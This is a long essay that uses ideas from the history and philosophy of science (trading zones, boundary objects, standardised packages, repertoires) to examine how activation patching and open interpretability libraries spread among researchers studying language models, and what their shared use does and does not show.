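Some trading zones eventually lead to agreement. Galison describes this with terms from linguistics. Groups that trade often develop a pidgin, a contact language with a small vocabulary and simplified grammar. If children grow up speaking it, they turn it into a creole, a full language. Galison thinks scientific trade can develop similarly, from a few common terms to a working set of procedures and then to a field in which students can train from the beginning. Biochemistry is his standard example.

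The wartime Radiation Laboratory at MIT was another, where physicists and engineers worked at neighbouring desks to build radar. Their techniques for assembling and testing circuits became courses, and after the war students could specialise in microwave electronics without first belonging to either field theory or traditional radio engineering. The mathematicians and string theorists also kept trading after they settled n₃. They wrote joint papers, held conferences, and within a few years were discussing whether to train students in both subjects.

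Exchanging tools can change how the groups think. Radio engineers often replaced a complicated component in their calculations with a simple "equivalent circuit" that had the same inputs and outputs. The theorist Julian Schwinger learned to do this for microwave equipment during World War II. Afterwards he took a similar approach to quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact. He put the unknown details of high-energy processes into a few parameters and calculated only what experimenters could measure. Most theorists came to accept this approach, called renormalization, though Paul Dirac resisted it until his death.

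Physicists who studied photographs of particle tracks analysed them with computer programs called PANG and KICK. The programs later spread to a rival tradition that relied on electronic counters, and Galison thinks they helped the two traditions merge.

Like the Leyden jar, shared tools can come before convergence and help bring it about, so a field whose members disagree about what their tools reveal may be at an early stage of a longer process. But Galison insists that nothing guarantees the later stages. After 1945, nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists had high hopes for a joint field called neutronics, but it more or less disappeared. He suggests that a pidgin is more likely to last when three or more groups share it, because no single group can then easily absorb it back into its own language. He calls this speculative, and it would be hard to test on so few cases.

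### When there is no common language

In *Trading zones revisited*, Collins, Evans and Gorman (2017) accept the problem Galison was trying to solve but think an in-between language is only one solution. They restate their 2007 classification, which sorts trading zones by how alike the groups become and how much coercion their cooperation takes. In biochemistry the groups cooperated voluntarily and merged, but other groups that cooperate voluntarily stay different. They may share an object that each uses in its own way, or learn to talk to each other like insiders without learning to do each other's work.

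In an enforced trade, only one side needs to understand what the work is for. Galley slaves can row without knowing that they are on a ship. A less brutal example is a contractor who installs a seismometer of a given sensitivity at a given place. The contractor doesn't need to know that physicists will use it to discard stretches of gravitational-wave data contaminated by ground vibrations.

Collins and Evans learned about the limits of this arrangement when their research group at Cardiff hired a software firm to build a program for its experiments. They expected the firm's programmers to adapt as they came to understand the research, but the firm did only what the researchers had specified in advance and charged extra for anything else. The group eventually employed a programmer who joined the team. Collins and Evans advise absorbing expertise rather than purchasing it whenever a group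 cannot specify everything at the outset.

The amendment weakens the inference from shared tools to shared theory in one way and strengthens it in another. Someone who downloads a finished tool may, like the physicists with their seismometer, have no contact with the people who made it. But Collins and colleagues also reserve the term "trading zone" for groups that have trouble translating each other's ideas. Groups without this trouble are simply trading, perhaps because they already agree. So groups can exchange a tool smoothly whether they disagree deeply or not at all.

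Galison himself limits the idea of a trading zone to distinct groups whose practices and values go together in fairly stable bundles. It does not fit William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, whom nobody can classify as either a theorist or an experimenter. If the same people write a software library, run the experiments and propose the theory, they are more like Thomson than like Bjorken, Drell and their readers. A trading zone could still exist between them and alignment researchers who only test a model's behaviour from outside.

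### Boundary objects

Galison's traders keep most of their beliefs out of the exchange. Other writers describe tools that have some of their makers' commitments built in. Star and Griesemer (1989) describe the weakest case in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*. They studied the early years of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, which the amateur naturalist Annie Alexander founded and paid for in 1908. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to find out which features of the environment limit where a species can live. He depended on amateur collectors who wanted to conserve California's wildlife, trappers who wanted money, and a university that wanted prestige.

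Grinnell got usable data from these people by standardizing what they did. Collectors had to record the place and time of each capture in a fixed format, and a course handout told them to "attend minutely to proper punctuation". They did not have to know any evolutionary theory. Still, Alexander complained that it was next to impossible to stop trappers from hitting animals on the head, which broke the skulls.

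Star and Griesemer call the specimens, field notes and maps boundary objects. Each group can adapt a boundary object to its own purposes, but the object stays stable enough for everyone to recognise it as the same thing. The collectors' maps of California showed trails and campsites, for example, while the biologists' maps filled the same outline with ecological "life zones". The museum was also a boundary object, from which people could take what they needed without discussing why. Other boundary objects were standard forms and the idea of a species, which doesn't exactly describe any particular specimen.

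The forms contained some theory, because they asked for the information Grinnell's ecological work required. Grinnell held that theory, but the collectors could fill in every line without holding it. Star and Griesemer conclude that standardizing methods is different from standardizing theory, and that people can cooperate without consensus. They admit that their account covers the director and the sponsor more fully than the collectors, so what the collectors believed is less certain.

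Galison regards boundary objects as a limiting case of a trading zone, in which groups share objects but no rules for combining them. He points out that the collections never became a field of their own.

### Standardised packages

Cancer research in the 1980s is a much stronger case. Fujimura, in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), drew on interviews and laboratory observation to explain why so many researchers took up one approach so quickly. They adopted a theory and a set of techniques together, a combination she calls a standardised package.

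The theory was that cancer begins when certain normal genes turn into cancer genes, or oncogenes. The techniques were recombinant DNA methods, which let biologists cut, join, copy and read DNA. These methods had once taken great skill. Separating lengths of DNA in a centrifuge required what biologists called "golden hands", and few people tried to separate DNA until companies sold standard equipment for a different method. By 1982 there was a laboratory manual with recipes, and researchers could order enzymes by post.

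Supporters of the oncogene theory then offered other scientists experiments they could do with these techniques. They also sent out probes, pieces of DNA for finding particular oncogenes. One laboratory received so many requests for probes that a technician worked full-time making and posting them, until the laboratory handed its stocks to a non-profit supplier. Fujimura calls the probes black boxes. Their makers had designed them around specific hypotheses about which genes cause cancer, so researchers who used the probes were also using those hypotheses.

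The approach grew quickly. The US National Institutes of Health created a funding category for oncogenes in 1983 and counted 54 projects worth $5.5 million. In 1987 it counted 648 worth $103.2 million. Some of this growth may have come from people learning to use a new label, but Fujimura also found laboratories and whole institutes that had changed what they worked on. One senior researcher who studied how radiation transforms cells sent a student to learn the techniques in order to test whether radiation acts on these genes.

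The shared tools' effect on what people believed is harder to judge. A graduate student who moved from immunology to oncogenes told Fujimura that his professor had said, "There's the funding, go for it", and added that he could always change later. Another researcher blamed the grant system, under which young scientists need quick results to win money and keep their jobs. Vincent DeVita, the director of the National Cancer Institute, said that members of Congress fell asleep when he explained molecular genetics but paid attention when he told them that they had cancer genes inside them. Fujimura judged that by 1984 people were joining mainly because so many others had. That year, the journal *Science* still described the evidence that oncogenes cause human cancers as circumstantial.

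The number of laboratories working on oncogenes was a poor measure of how well anyone had confirmed the theory, though none of this makes the theory wrong. The package did produce agreement about how to study cancer, partly through money and convenience.

### Repertoires

In *Repertoires*, Ankeny and Leonelli (2016) give a still broader account of what spreads. They study how scientific communities organize themselves, especially in large projects that cross disciplines, and define a repertoire as a set of skills, behaviours and other components that fit together well. The HPS Podcast's summary of the idea also lists methods, materials, institutions, a common language and typical ways of publishing. If a tool belongs to a repertoire, people who adopt the tool should tend to pick up some of these other components.

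It is disputed how tightly the parts of a repertoire hold together. Dietrich and Crowe (2018), in *Repertoires and the Problem of Piecemeal Change*, argue that the components vary individually, so a repertoire should rarely persist or change as a whole. They also think that science can succeed without keeping the same components. If they are right, a laboratory could easily take one instrument from a repertoire and ignore the rest. Sample (2016), in *Silent Performances*, objects that the framework still views science from the inside. That could be a problem because, as DeVita's speeches to Congress suggest, part of the reason for the oncogene boom lay well outside any laboratory.

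### What one would expect to see

These accounts are mostly histories and were not written as forecasts, but each suggests what we should see when a tool spreads with a shared theory or without one.

| Account | Without a shared theory | With a shared theory, or moving towards one |
|---|---|---|
| Trading zone | Users follow the same procedure and accept its results, but explain them differently. The tool survives when one group changes its theory. | The common vocabulary grows, and students train in the shared area from the start. |
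| Boundary object | Groups share labels and formats, and each adds its own interpretation. | The separate uses become more alike, and groups start to ask the same questions of the shared objects. |
| Standardised package | Newcomers apply the techniques to the questions they already had. | Newcomers take up the theory's questions along with its techniques. |
| Repertoire | Laboratories take the tool and keep their own training, language and publishing habits. | The tool arrives together with these other habits. |

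Two of these signs should be relatively easy to check. One is whether people change their questions after adopting a tool, as the radiation researcher did. This is better evidence than the number of users, but it doesn't distinguish people who believe the theory from people who are following the funding. Telling them apart requires asking them or watching what they do when the funding moves elsewhere.

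The other sign is whether the tool remains useful if the theory fails. Spectroscopy survived the arrival of quantum mechanics. Recombinant DNA techniques would presumably have survived the failure of the oncogene theory too, because biologists were using them on many other problems. The probes would have become much less useful. Even within one package, then, some tools depend on the theory far more than others, so it makes little sense to ask whether a field's tools as a group depend on its theory. In interpretability, a library that lets researchers read and change activations may be more like a general DNA technique, while a set of components trained under an assumption about features may be more like a probe.

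### Transformers as a shared tool

Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, apply some of these ideas to machine learning, though to the transformer architecture rather than to tools for interpreting it. Engineers designed transformers for translation, and other researchers then adopted them for images, speech and protein structure. Computer vision researchers could now read papers about language and borrow techniques from them. Fishman and Hancox-Li call this benefit "unity of tools" and suggest that transformers act as trading zones or boundary objects, which let people collaborate through local understanding without agreeing on everything.

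They distinguish this from the claim that the different fields are studying the same underlying thing, for which they found little support. By their account, machine learning researchers had adopted transformers because they worked, without a common explanation of why. Nobody could say whether a model that handles many tasks uses the same mechanisms for all of them or is more like many models glued together.

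Fishman and Hancox-Li also give a reason a tool might spread that has little to do with trade or theory. Researchers had spent years building software such as PyTorch and TensorFlow and developing intuitions about neural networks, so trying anything else was hard, and each further success made it harder. Some of the advantage of transformers on images came from engineering improvements that also worked in other networks. Convolutional networks, an older design, became competitive again on large image datasets when researchers added some of these improvements.

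They worry about what this does to the sciences that borrow methods from machine learning. Scientists who reach the same result by several methods, as Skaer did, can be more confident of it even when they are unsure which method to trust. If one family of methods crowds out the others, scientists may have nothing to compare its results with. The alternatives would have to be good enough to give meaningful answers, and methods seldom get that good unless people spend time and money developing them.

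## Activation patching and the different questions it is used to answer

In activation patching, researchers replace an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run and see how the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) calls this a standard way to find which parts of a language model matter for a behaviour. Several groups developed this shared tool for different purposes and under different names, and they took a successful patch to show different things.

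### How a patch works

Many patching studies use a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called indirect object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They gave GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The task suits experiments because the answer is a single token and has one obvious wrong alternative, "John". A language model gives every token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities, so researchers can measure success by subtracting John's logit from Mary's.

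A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and save its activations. This is the clean run.
2. Run it on a version with a different right answer, for example one in which Mary gives the drink and "John" should come next. This is the corrupted run.
3. Run the corrupted sentence again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with the value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.
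4. Measure the output, and repeat the third step for every component of interest.

The usual score is the share of the lost performance that the patch brings back:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose that Mary's logit minus John's is 3 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, and that patching one head raises it to 2. The recovery is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1), or 0.75. A score of 0 would mean that the patch did nothing, and a score of 1 that it restored the original preference completely. (These numbers are invented.)

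The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If the corrupted prompt names the Louvre instead, patching finds components that deal with the landmark. If it is an Italian translation, patching finds components that deal with the language. Neither experiment will find a component that behaves the same way on both prompts, even if the model could not answer without it. The main advantage of patching over ablation, an older method, is that patching can isolate the effect of a specific difference between prompts, whereas ablation sets an activation to zero and so removes everything it carried.

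### Restoring and corrupting give different answers

Researchers can also run the experiment in the other direction, by putting a corrupted activation into a clean run and seeing whether the behaviour breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and call the restoring version denoising. It would be natural to expect the two to find the same components, but they often don't. Suppose that a behaviour depends on two components, A and B:

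| | Restore A alone in the corrupted run | Corrupt A alone in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour needs both A and B | Nothing happens, because B is still corrupted | The behaviour breaks |
| Either A or B is enough | The behaviour returns | Nothing happens, because B still works |

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the first row with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer produces "Prize" when both words are present. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Restoring only the head doesn't recover "Prize", because the neuron also needs "Peace", but restoring only the neuron recovers it fully, because the neuron's saved value already reflects both words. Restoring components one at a time would therefore find the neuron and miss everything that feeds it, while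 corrupting them one at a time would find the whole circuit.

Wang and colleagues found the second row's pattern in a real model, GPT-2 small. They had identified three "name mover" heads that copy the right name into the model's prediction, and they disabled all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally did little of this copying took over. They suspected that this redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Anyone who judged the name movers only by the effect of disabling them would have concluded that they hardly matter.

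*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score other models' responses, describes corrupting activations as a measure of necessity and restoring them as a measure of sufficiency. These labels are common but need care. The name movers do most of the copying in an ordinary run, but the model can still do the task without them, so they are not strictly necessary. A restored neuron's activation already reflects the work of earlier layers, so the neuron is not sufficient on its own.

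### Several origins

Patching came into the study of language models from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step. For instance, a drug might give patients headaches, and the aspirin they take in response might also affect their recovery. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate steps.

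Vig and colleagues used patching to study gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of "he" to "she" of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1. To measure a neuron's share of this change, they kept the word "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it would have had with "man". They did the same with attention heads, on sentences where the model had to identify whom a pronoun referred to. Changing 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. For Vig and colleagues, a successful patch showed that a component carries part of an input's effect to the output, but not what the component computes.

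Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, intervened on a network to find out whether it followed a particular algorithm. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, developed this into a general method and explained it with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores the sum at some location, and then adds z. To test this, they would run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the activation at that location with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. They called this swap an interchange intervention.

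The operation is the same as in mediation analysis, but the claim is much stronger. The hypothesized algorithm predicts the exact answer for every pair of inputs, so a change in the output isn't enough to confirm it. If every prediction is correct, the location plays the role of a variable in the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues called the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. In practice the match is usually partial, so they later scored a hypothesis by the percentage of its predictions that were correct.

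Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, investigated where a language model stores facts. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the name, brought back 8.7 points. Most of this effect came through the MLPs. Meng and colleagues called the procedure causal tracing and took its results to show where the model recalls a fact. They then proposed that MLPs in the middle layers store facts, and tested this by rewriting the weights of one such MLP with an editing method they called ROME. The edit could make the model place the Space Needle in Paris.

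Wang and colleagues wanted to find a whole circuit. Replacing a head's output normally affects everything in later layers, which makes it hard to tell whether one head influences another directly. So they introduced path patching, in which only one chosen component receives the replaced value, and a successful patch established one connection in the circuit. Working backwards from the output, they identified 26 heads. Roughly, some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others use this to steer attention away from the repeated name, and the name movers copy the remaining one. The circuit also included induction heads, which mainly passed on the position of the repeated name instead of predicting the next word.

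When Wang and colleagues knocked out the rest of the model's heads, their circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. It did less well on a harder test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether performance fell equally in both. A deliberate search found sets of heads for which the two results differed by as much as 87% of the original logit difference. Wang and colleagues said that their circuit fails the most challenging tests.

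This work took a great deal of manual effort, and in 2023 Arthur Conmy and others published a way to automate the search for circuits. Testing every connection separately is slow, so researchers also began to estimate the effects with gradients. A gradient says how much the output would change for a tiny change in an activation. If L is the measure of success and a an activation, the estimate for restoring a is

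effect ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂L/∂a

which gives a score for every component from a handful of runs. The estimate can be wrong when the output does not change in proportion to the activation. The user then keeps the components or connections with the highest scores. A high score is evidence that something belongs in the circuit, but nobody has to say in advance what it does there.

Heimersheim and Nanda list interchange intervention, causal tracing and causal mediation analysis as other names for activation patching. They advise against "causal tracing" because some people use it only for the version with noise, while others use it for restoring activations in general. "Activation patching" is becoming ambiguous too. *PatchBench* (2026) uses the term for a way to repair a model that gives harmful responses. A patch succeeds there if it corrects the responses to the original prompt and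 similar harmful prompts without changing responses to harmless ones, even if nobody learns how the model works.

### Corruption and metric

Zhang and Nanda ran the first systematic comparison of these variants after noticing that almost every paper had its own way of corrupting prompts and scoring the results. They repeated the experiment on facts, corrupting the prompts first with noise and then with ordinary substitutions, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". With noise, they got a clear peak around layer 16, much as Meng and colleagues had. The peak was two to five times higher with noise than with substitutions, where it was hardly noticeable.

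Meng and colleagues also restored several neighbouring layers at a time. When Zhang and Nanda restored one layer at a time and added up the effects, the peak fell further. Several layers may do something together that none does alone, so a peak found by restoring several layers at once describes the group.

Noise may do more than remove information. On a clean sentence about Mary and John, the name mover heads direct 0.58 of their attention to the right name. After a substitution, the same pattern appears with the names exchanged. After noise, the heads put 0.26 of their attention on one name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a state unlike those that occurred in training, though they call the evidence tentative. They do not say that results from noise are illusory. On some arithmetic problems, substitutions gave the sharper peak.

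The results also depend on which word researchers corrupt. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name movers when they changed the second mention of the giver, but almost every variant found all three when they changed the other two names. The results differ because the two corruptions remove different information. A researcher who had run only the first experiment would have left the most important heads out of the circuit.

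The choice of metric can also hide a component's effect. Wang and colleagues had found two heads that make the right answer less likely. Zhang and Nanda missed one of them when they measured the probability of the right name, because that probability was already about 0.03 in the corrupted run and could barely fall further. They recommend the logit difference, which Heimersheim and Nanda also trust most, but it can still mislead. In the invented example above, a patch that damaged the model until it had no preference between the names would move the difference from −1 to 0 and score a recovery of 0.25 without restoring anything. Checking the two logits separately would reveal this.

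### Patching a single direction

Patching a head's whole output replaces all the information it carries. Researchers who think of features as directions would rather change an activation along one direction and leave the rest unchanged. Geiger, Wu and others developed a method that learns the direction from data by searching for one that produces the predicted outputs when patched.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and colleagues, warns that such a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. Their toy example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units. The first and third units hold x, and the second holds 0 for every input. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the first unit has no effect on it. When the network runs on 1, its hidden values are (1, 0, 1). Patching in a run on 5 along the direction that combines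 the first two units equally changes these values to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The patch works perfectly, but it combines a unit that the output ignores with a unit that never varies. The third unit, which carries the number in every normal run, still holds 1. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion and reported similar cases in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. To detect these illusions, they removed the part of a direction that the next set of weights ignores and patched along the rest. If most of the effect disappeared, they counted the original patch as an illusion.

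*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to the third unit alone, which both sides accept as the real pathway. Patching it changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so part of the third unit's direction counts as ignored. With that part removed, the patch changes the output only to 1.8, so by this test the real pathway is also an illusion.

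They also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak. The patches produced the predicted answer at most 4.2% of the time, which they interpreted as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had instead relied on how far the logits moved.

The reply seems right about the test, but the toy patch still gets its effect by giving the second unit a value that no input would produce. Wu and colleagues accept this but reject the word "illusion". They think the patch reveals something true about the network's geometry and perhaps a second valid description of what it computes. Both sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether a pathway has to operate in normal runs to count as part of the explanation. This matters to anyone who wants to know how the network usually gets its answers, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to control it. Similarly, physicists could control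 holes in a semiconductor very well, but Gelfert still doubted that holes were the things they were controlling.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Hacking's third test is whether people can use an object to do something else. Meng and colleagues appeared to pass it, since they located facts by tracing and then changed them by editing weights in the same region. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether the edits' success was related to the location that tracing had identified.

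"Does Localization Inform Editing?" tested 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. For each fact, it measured how strongly causal tracing linked the fact to a layer and how well ROME, an editing method, worked at that layer. If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, the two measures should rise together. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

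Part of the reason is that ROME works almost anywhere. On average it achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But they found much the same with another dataset, other measures of success and other editing methods. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the model to give the right answer to a noisy prompt. Even in the noisy-prompt task, which closely imitates causal tracing, the tracing results explained only about 3% more of the variation.

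Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with revealing the importance of the last token of the subject's name. In their view, tracing shows where information is present as the model runs, which is a different question from where an edit will change what the model says. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so.

This weakens a common way of confirming findings in interpretability, in which researchers find a component, change it, and take the changed behaviour as proof that they had found the right place. They need to compare the edit with edits elsewhere. If those work equally well, the researchers have shown that they can change the behaviour but have little evidence of where the model produced it.

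### One task analysed 15,840 ways

Patching experiments involve many choices, and a study that varies one or two of them cannot show how much the rest matter. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven together. Mahale's motive was the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how their systems work. A circuit might seem a natural form for that documentation, so Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same model and software would submit compatible accounts.

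The model was GPT-2 small and the task was indirect object identification. One published library found all the circuits, using gradient approximations instead of exact patching. Mahale varied the search objective, the way of removing components, the corruption, the metric, the size threshold, the prompts and the random seed, and took every option from published work. The plan, fixed in advance, had 18,480 combinations. One of the seven search objectives crashed every time, even though indirect object identification was the library's own standard task, so 15,840 combinations remained. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and in the others no circuit met the threshold.

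A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about whether the behaviour came mainly from early, middle or late layers and how widely it was spread. The claims differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common claim (41.1%) was that the behaviour was spread widely over early layers, and the next (28.5%) was that it came from a few components in late layers. Mahale's most lenient standard had required at least 80% agreement on a single claim.

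The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of the edges (connections between components) that appeared in either one. The circuits also did not seem to be different ways of producing the same results. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on a given sentence about 60% of the time, almost exactly what one would expect by chance given their accuracy.

Some of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, and a circuit of 10 edges can share at most 0.1% of the combined edges with one of 10,000. Nearly a fifth of all pairs were of this kind. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and dropped size from the claim, the share of pairs that differed fell to 27.1%. This is a fairer estimate of how often analysts would disagree about where in the model the behaviour happens, and it is still high for a legal document. Fixing the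 metric, the most influential of the seven choices, reduced disagreement much less, and the full claims still differed in 59.4% of pairs. Changing the random seed made almost no difference.

Mahale also compared the discovered circuits with random ones. At a fixed size, claims differed in 27.5% of pairs for the discovered circuits and 42.3% for the random ones. Pooling all sizes made the random circuits look more stable only because a large random circuit touches every component and so always yields the same claim. The search therefore did better than chance, but not reliably enough to give two analysts the same answer.

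The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale says that it shows nothing about larger models. A second study, on the model Pythia-160m, was planned in detail but had not yet been run. The results also depend on which circuits passed the threshold. It rejected most circuits under three of the four metrics, so the fourth accounted for 52% of those that passed. Because the library relied on approximations, the study does not show how much the results of careful exact patching would vary. It does seriously undermine the practice of running an automatic search once and calling the result "the circuit".

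### How much the groups share

The researchers in this history all perform the same operation, in which they save an activation, put it into another run and measure the output. They can read and repeat one another's experiments. They also treat each other's results as relevant, much as Abraham, Lorentz and Einstein all accepted that measurements of fast electrons bore on their theories. Hase and colleagues could test Meng and colleagues' account of how models store facts because both groups agreed on what the tracing had measured.

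Researchers who use activation patching also share some ontology, but most of it comes from the network's design. They agree that GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and that each adds a vector to the residual stream, because engineers built it that way. The open questions are about what researchers say they have found in the network, such as a store of facts, a variable in an algorithm or a circuit. Here, a successful patch can mean that a component transmits an effect, plays a stated role, holds a fact or belongs on a list of important connections, so a result that answers one group's question may not answer another's.

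The best evidence for a shared object concerns single heads. Zhang and Nanda varied the corruption and the metric. They missed many of the heads that Wang and colleagues had found, but every head they detected from the main classes was already in that circuit. As with the early evidence for dense bodies, the same things keep showing up before anyone fully understands them. The evidence for heads is weaker, though, because both groups patched the same model on the same task, so their results could share artifacts. Agreement with methods that do not rely on patching would count for more. The evidence for whole circuits is weaker still, given how much Mahale's depended on the settings.

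Some researchers are trying to supply a common theory. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers a mathematical foundation for mechanistic interpretability, with interchange interventions at its centre. Barez and colleagues describe how once-separate research communities increasingly came together under the name "mechanistic interpretability". The indirect-object task has also become something like one of Kuhn's model problems. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because many earlier findings are available for comparison.

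If patching were spreading as a standardised package with causal abstraction as its theory, newcomers would state an algorithm and then check whether the network follows it. Automated searches make it easy to skip stating the algorithm, since a user can obtain a circuit without any hypothesis about what its parts do.

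## Open software libraries and shared model checkpoints

Most researchers who patch activations use libraries and trained models made by other people. A library's default settings and its names for the parts of a network can affect what they find, as can any quirks particular to the model.

### One intervention from start to finish

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give a small example using Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. By raising the activations of three neurons, they make the model reverse the meaning of its answer and produce "lie" where it would have produced "truth". The steps are much the same in any library:

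1. Load the model. The user gives its name on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, and the library downloads the weights.
2. Name a location. Here it is the MLP in layer 16, and the neurons are numbers 394, 5490 and 8929.
3. Write a hook, a short function that runs whenever the computation reaches that location. This one sets the three neurons to 10 at the last token.
4. Run the model on "The truth is the". The hook overwrites the three numbers, and the later layers compute from the new values. A hook that only copied the numbers would leave the output unchanged.
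5. Remove the hook, run the model again and compare the two predictions. A forgotten hook goes on changing every later run.

To patch an activation, the user would write in a value saved from another run instead of the number 10.

PyTorch, the general-purpose software that runs most of these models, already supports hooks. But developers give the same part different names in different models, so a script written for one model often fails on the next. Interpretability libraries handle this in different ways so that users don't have to.

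### What each library standardises

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after he left Anthropic's interpretability team and became "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling", according to the library's documentation. The library originally rebuilt every supported model inside one common implementation. It always named the residual stream entering the first layer `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`, whichever company had trained the model, so code written for one model worked on the others.

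The drawback was that somebody had to rebuild each new architecture by hand. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls any difference between the copy and the original "a latent source of bugs". TransformerLens' *Special Cases* describes a small difference found in a test on Mixtral, a model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. A tiny numerical error can change which sub-networks receive the token, and the errors in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, keeps the developer's own code and wraps it in an adapter that translates its names into common ones. It supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, and tests compare each adapter's outputs with the original's.

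The new version also changed a default that affects what users measure. The old version altered a model's weights while loading them. In models like GPT-2, for example, it subtracted the average from whatever each component adds to the residual stream. This doesn't affect the predictions, because the model removes that average before using the result, but it changes the activations. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, version 3.0 leaves the weights unchanged unless the user requests the old processing. Two people can load GPT-2 small, read the activation with the same name and get different numbers from models that behave identically, so anyone who reports the size or direction of an activation needs to say which version they used.

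Common names work well as long as models resemble one another. Mamba models process text without attention heads, and TransformerLens supports them only experimentally. Its main tests do not cover them because of what the documentation calls "transformer-shaped assumptions". The library has a function that turns part of Mamba-2's computation into something like an attention pattern, which researchers can compare with a transformer's. This may be useful, but it describes Mamba-2 in terms developed for transformers.

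The nnsight library mostly keeps the names that developers chose and standardises how researchers write down an experiment. Before running anything, it records the user's instructions for reading and changing the model's values as a graph. A value cannot be used to change something it depends on, so within one run a researcher cannot overwrite layer 10 with a number from layer 20. The user can save the graph as a file or, by adding "remote=True", send it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a free service that keeps large models loaded and lets many people experiment on the same copy. Sharing a copy saves considerable GPU memory, since a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte. The newer library nnterp adds common names on top of nnsight.

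Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others at Stanford, several of whom had worked on causal abstraction, released pyvene in 2024. Users describe an intervention in a configuration that lists the layer, the component and the kind of change, then supply a "base" input and one or more "source" inputs from which to take activations. These are the terms used for interchange interventions. Pyvene can also train an intervention, for instance by searching for the direction that produces a predicted answer. Still, users can run it without specifying which algorithm they think the network follows.

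Other tools are built on a particular idea of what is inside a model. SAELens trains and loads sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts published SAEs, has pages for individual entries, which typically show the passages that activate the entry most strongly and the tokens it makes more or less likely. Visitors therefore judge an entry from much the same display.

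Anthropic's circuit-tracer (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is the most opinionated of these tools. It looks for circuits made of features instead of heads. The features come from transcoders, which are related to SAEs and predict an MLP's output from its input using a few active features. Given one prompt, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the library takes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability. It then calculates how much each active feature contributed directly to each later feature and to the output. The user removes the weaker connections, names the remaining features after looking at example texts, and groups similar ones.

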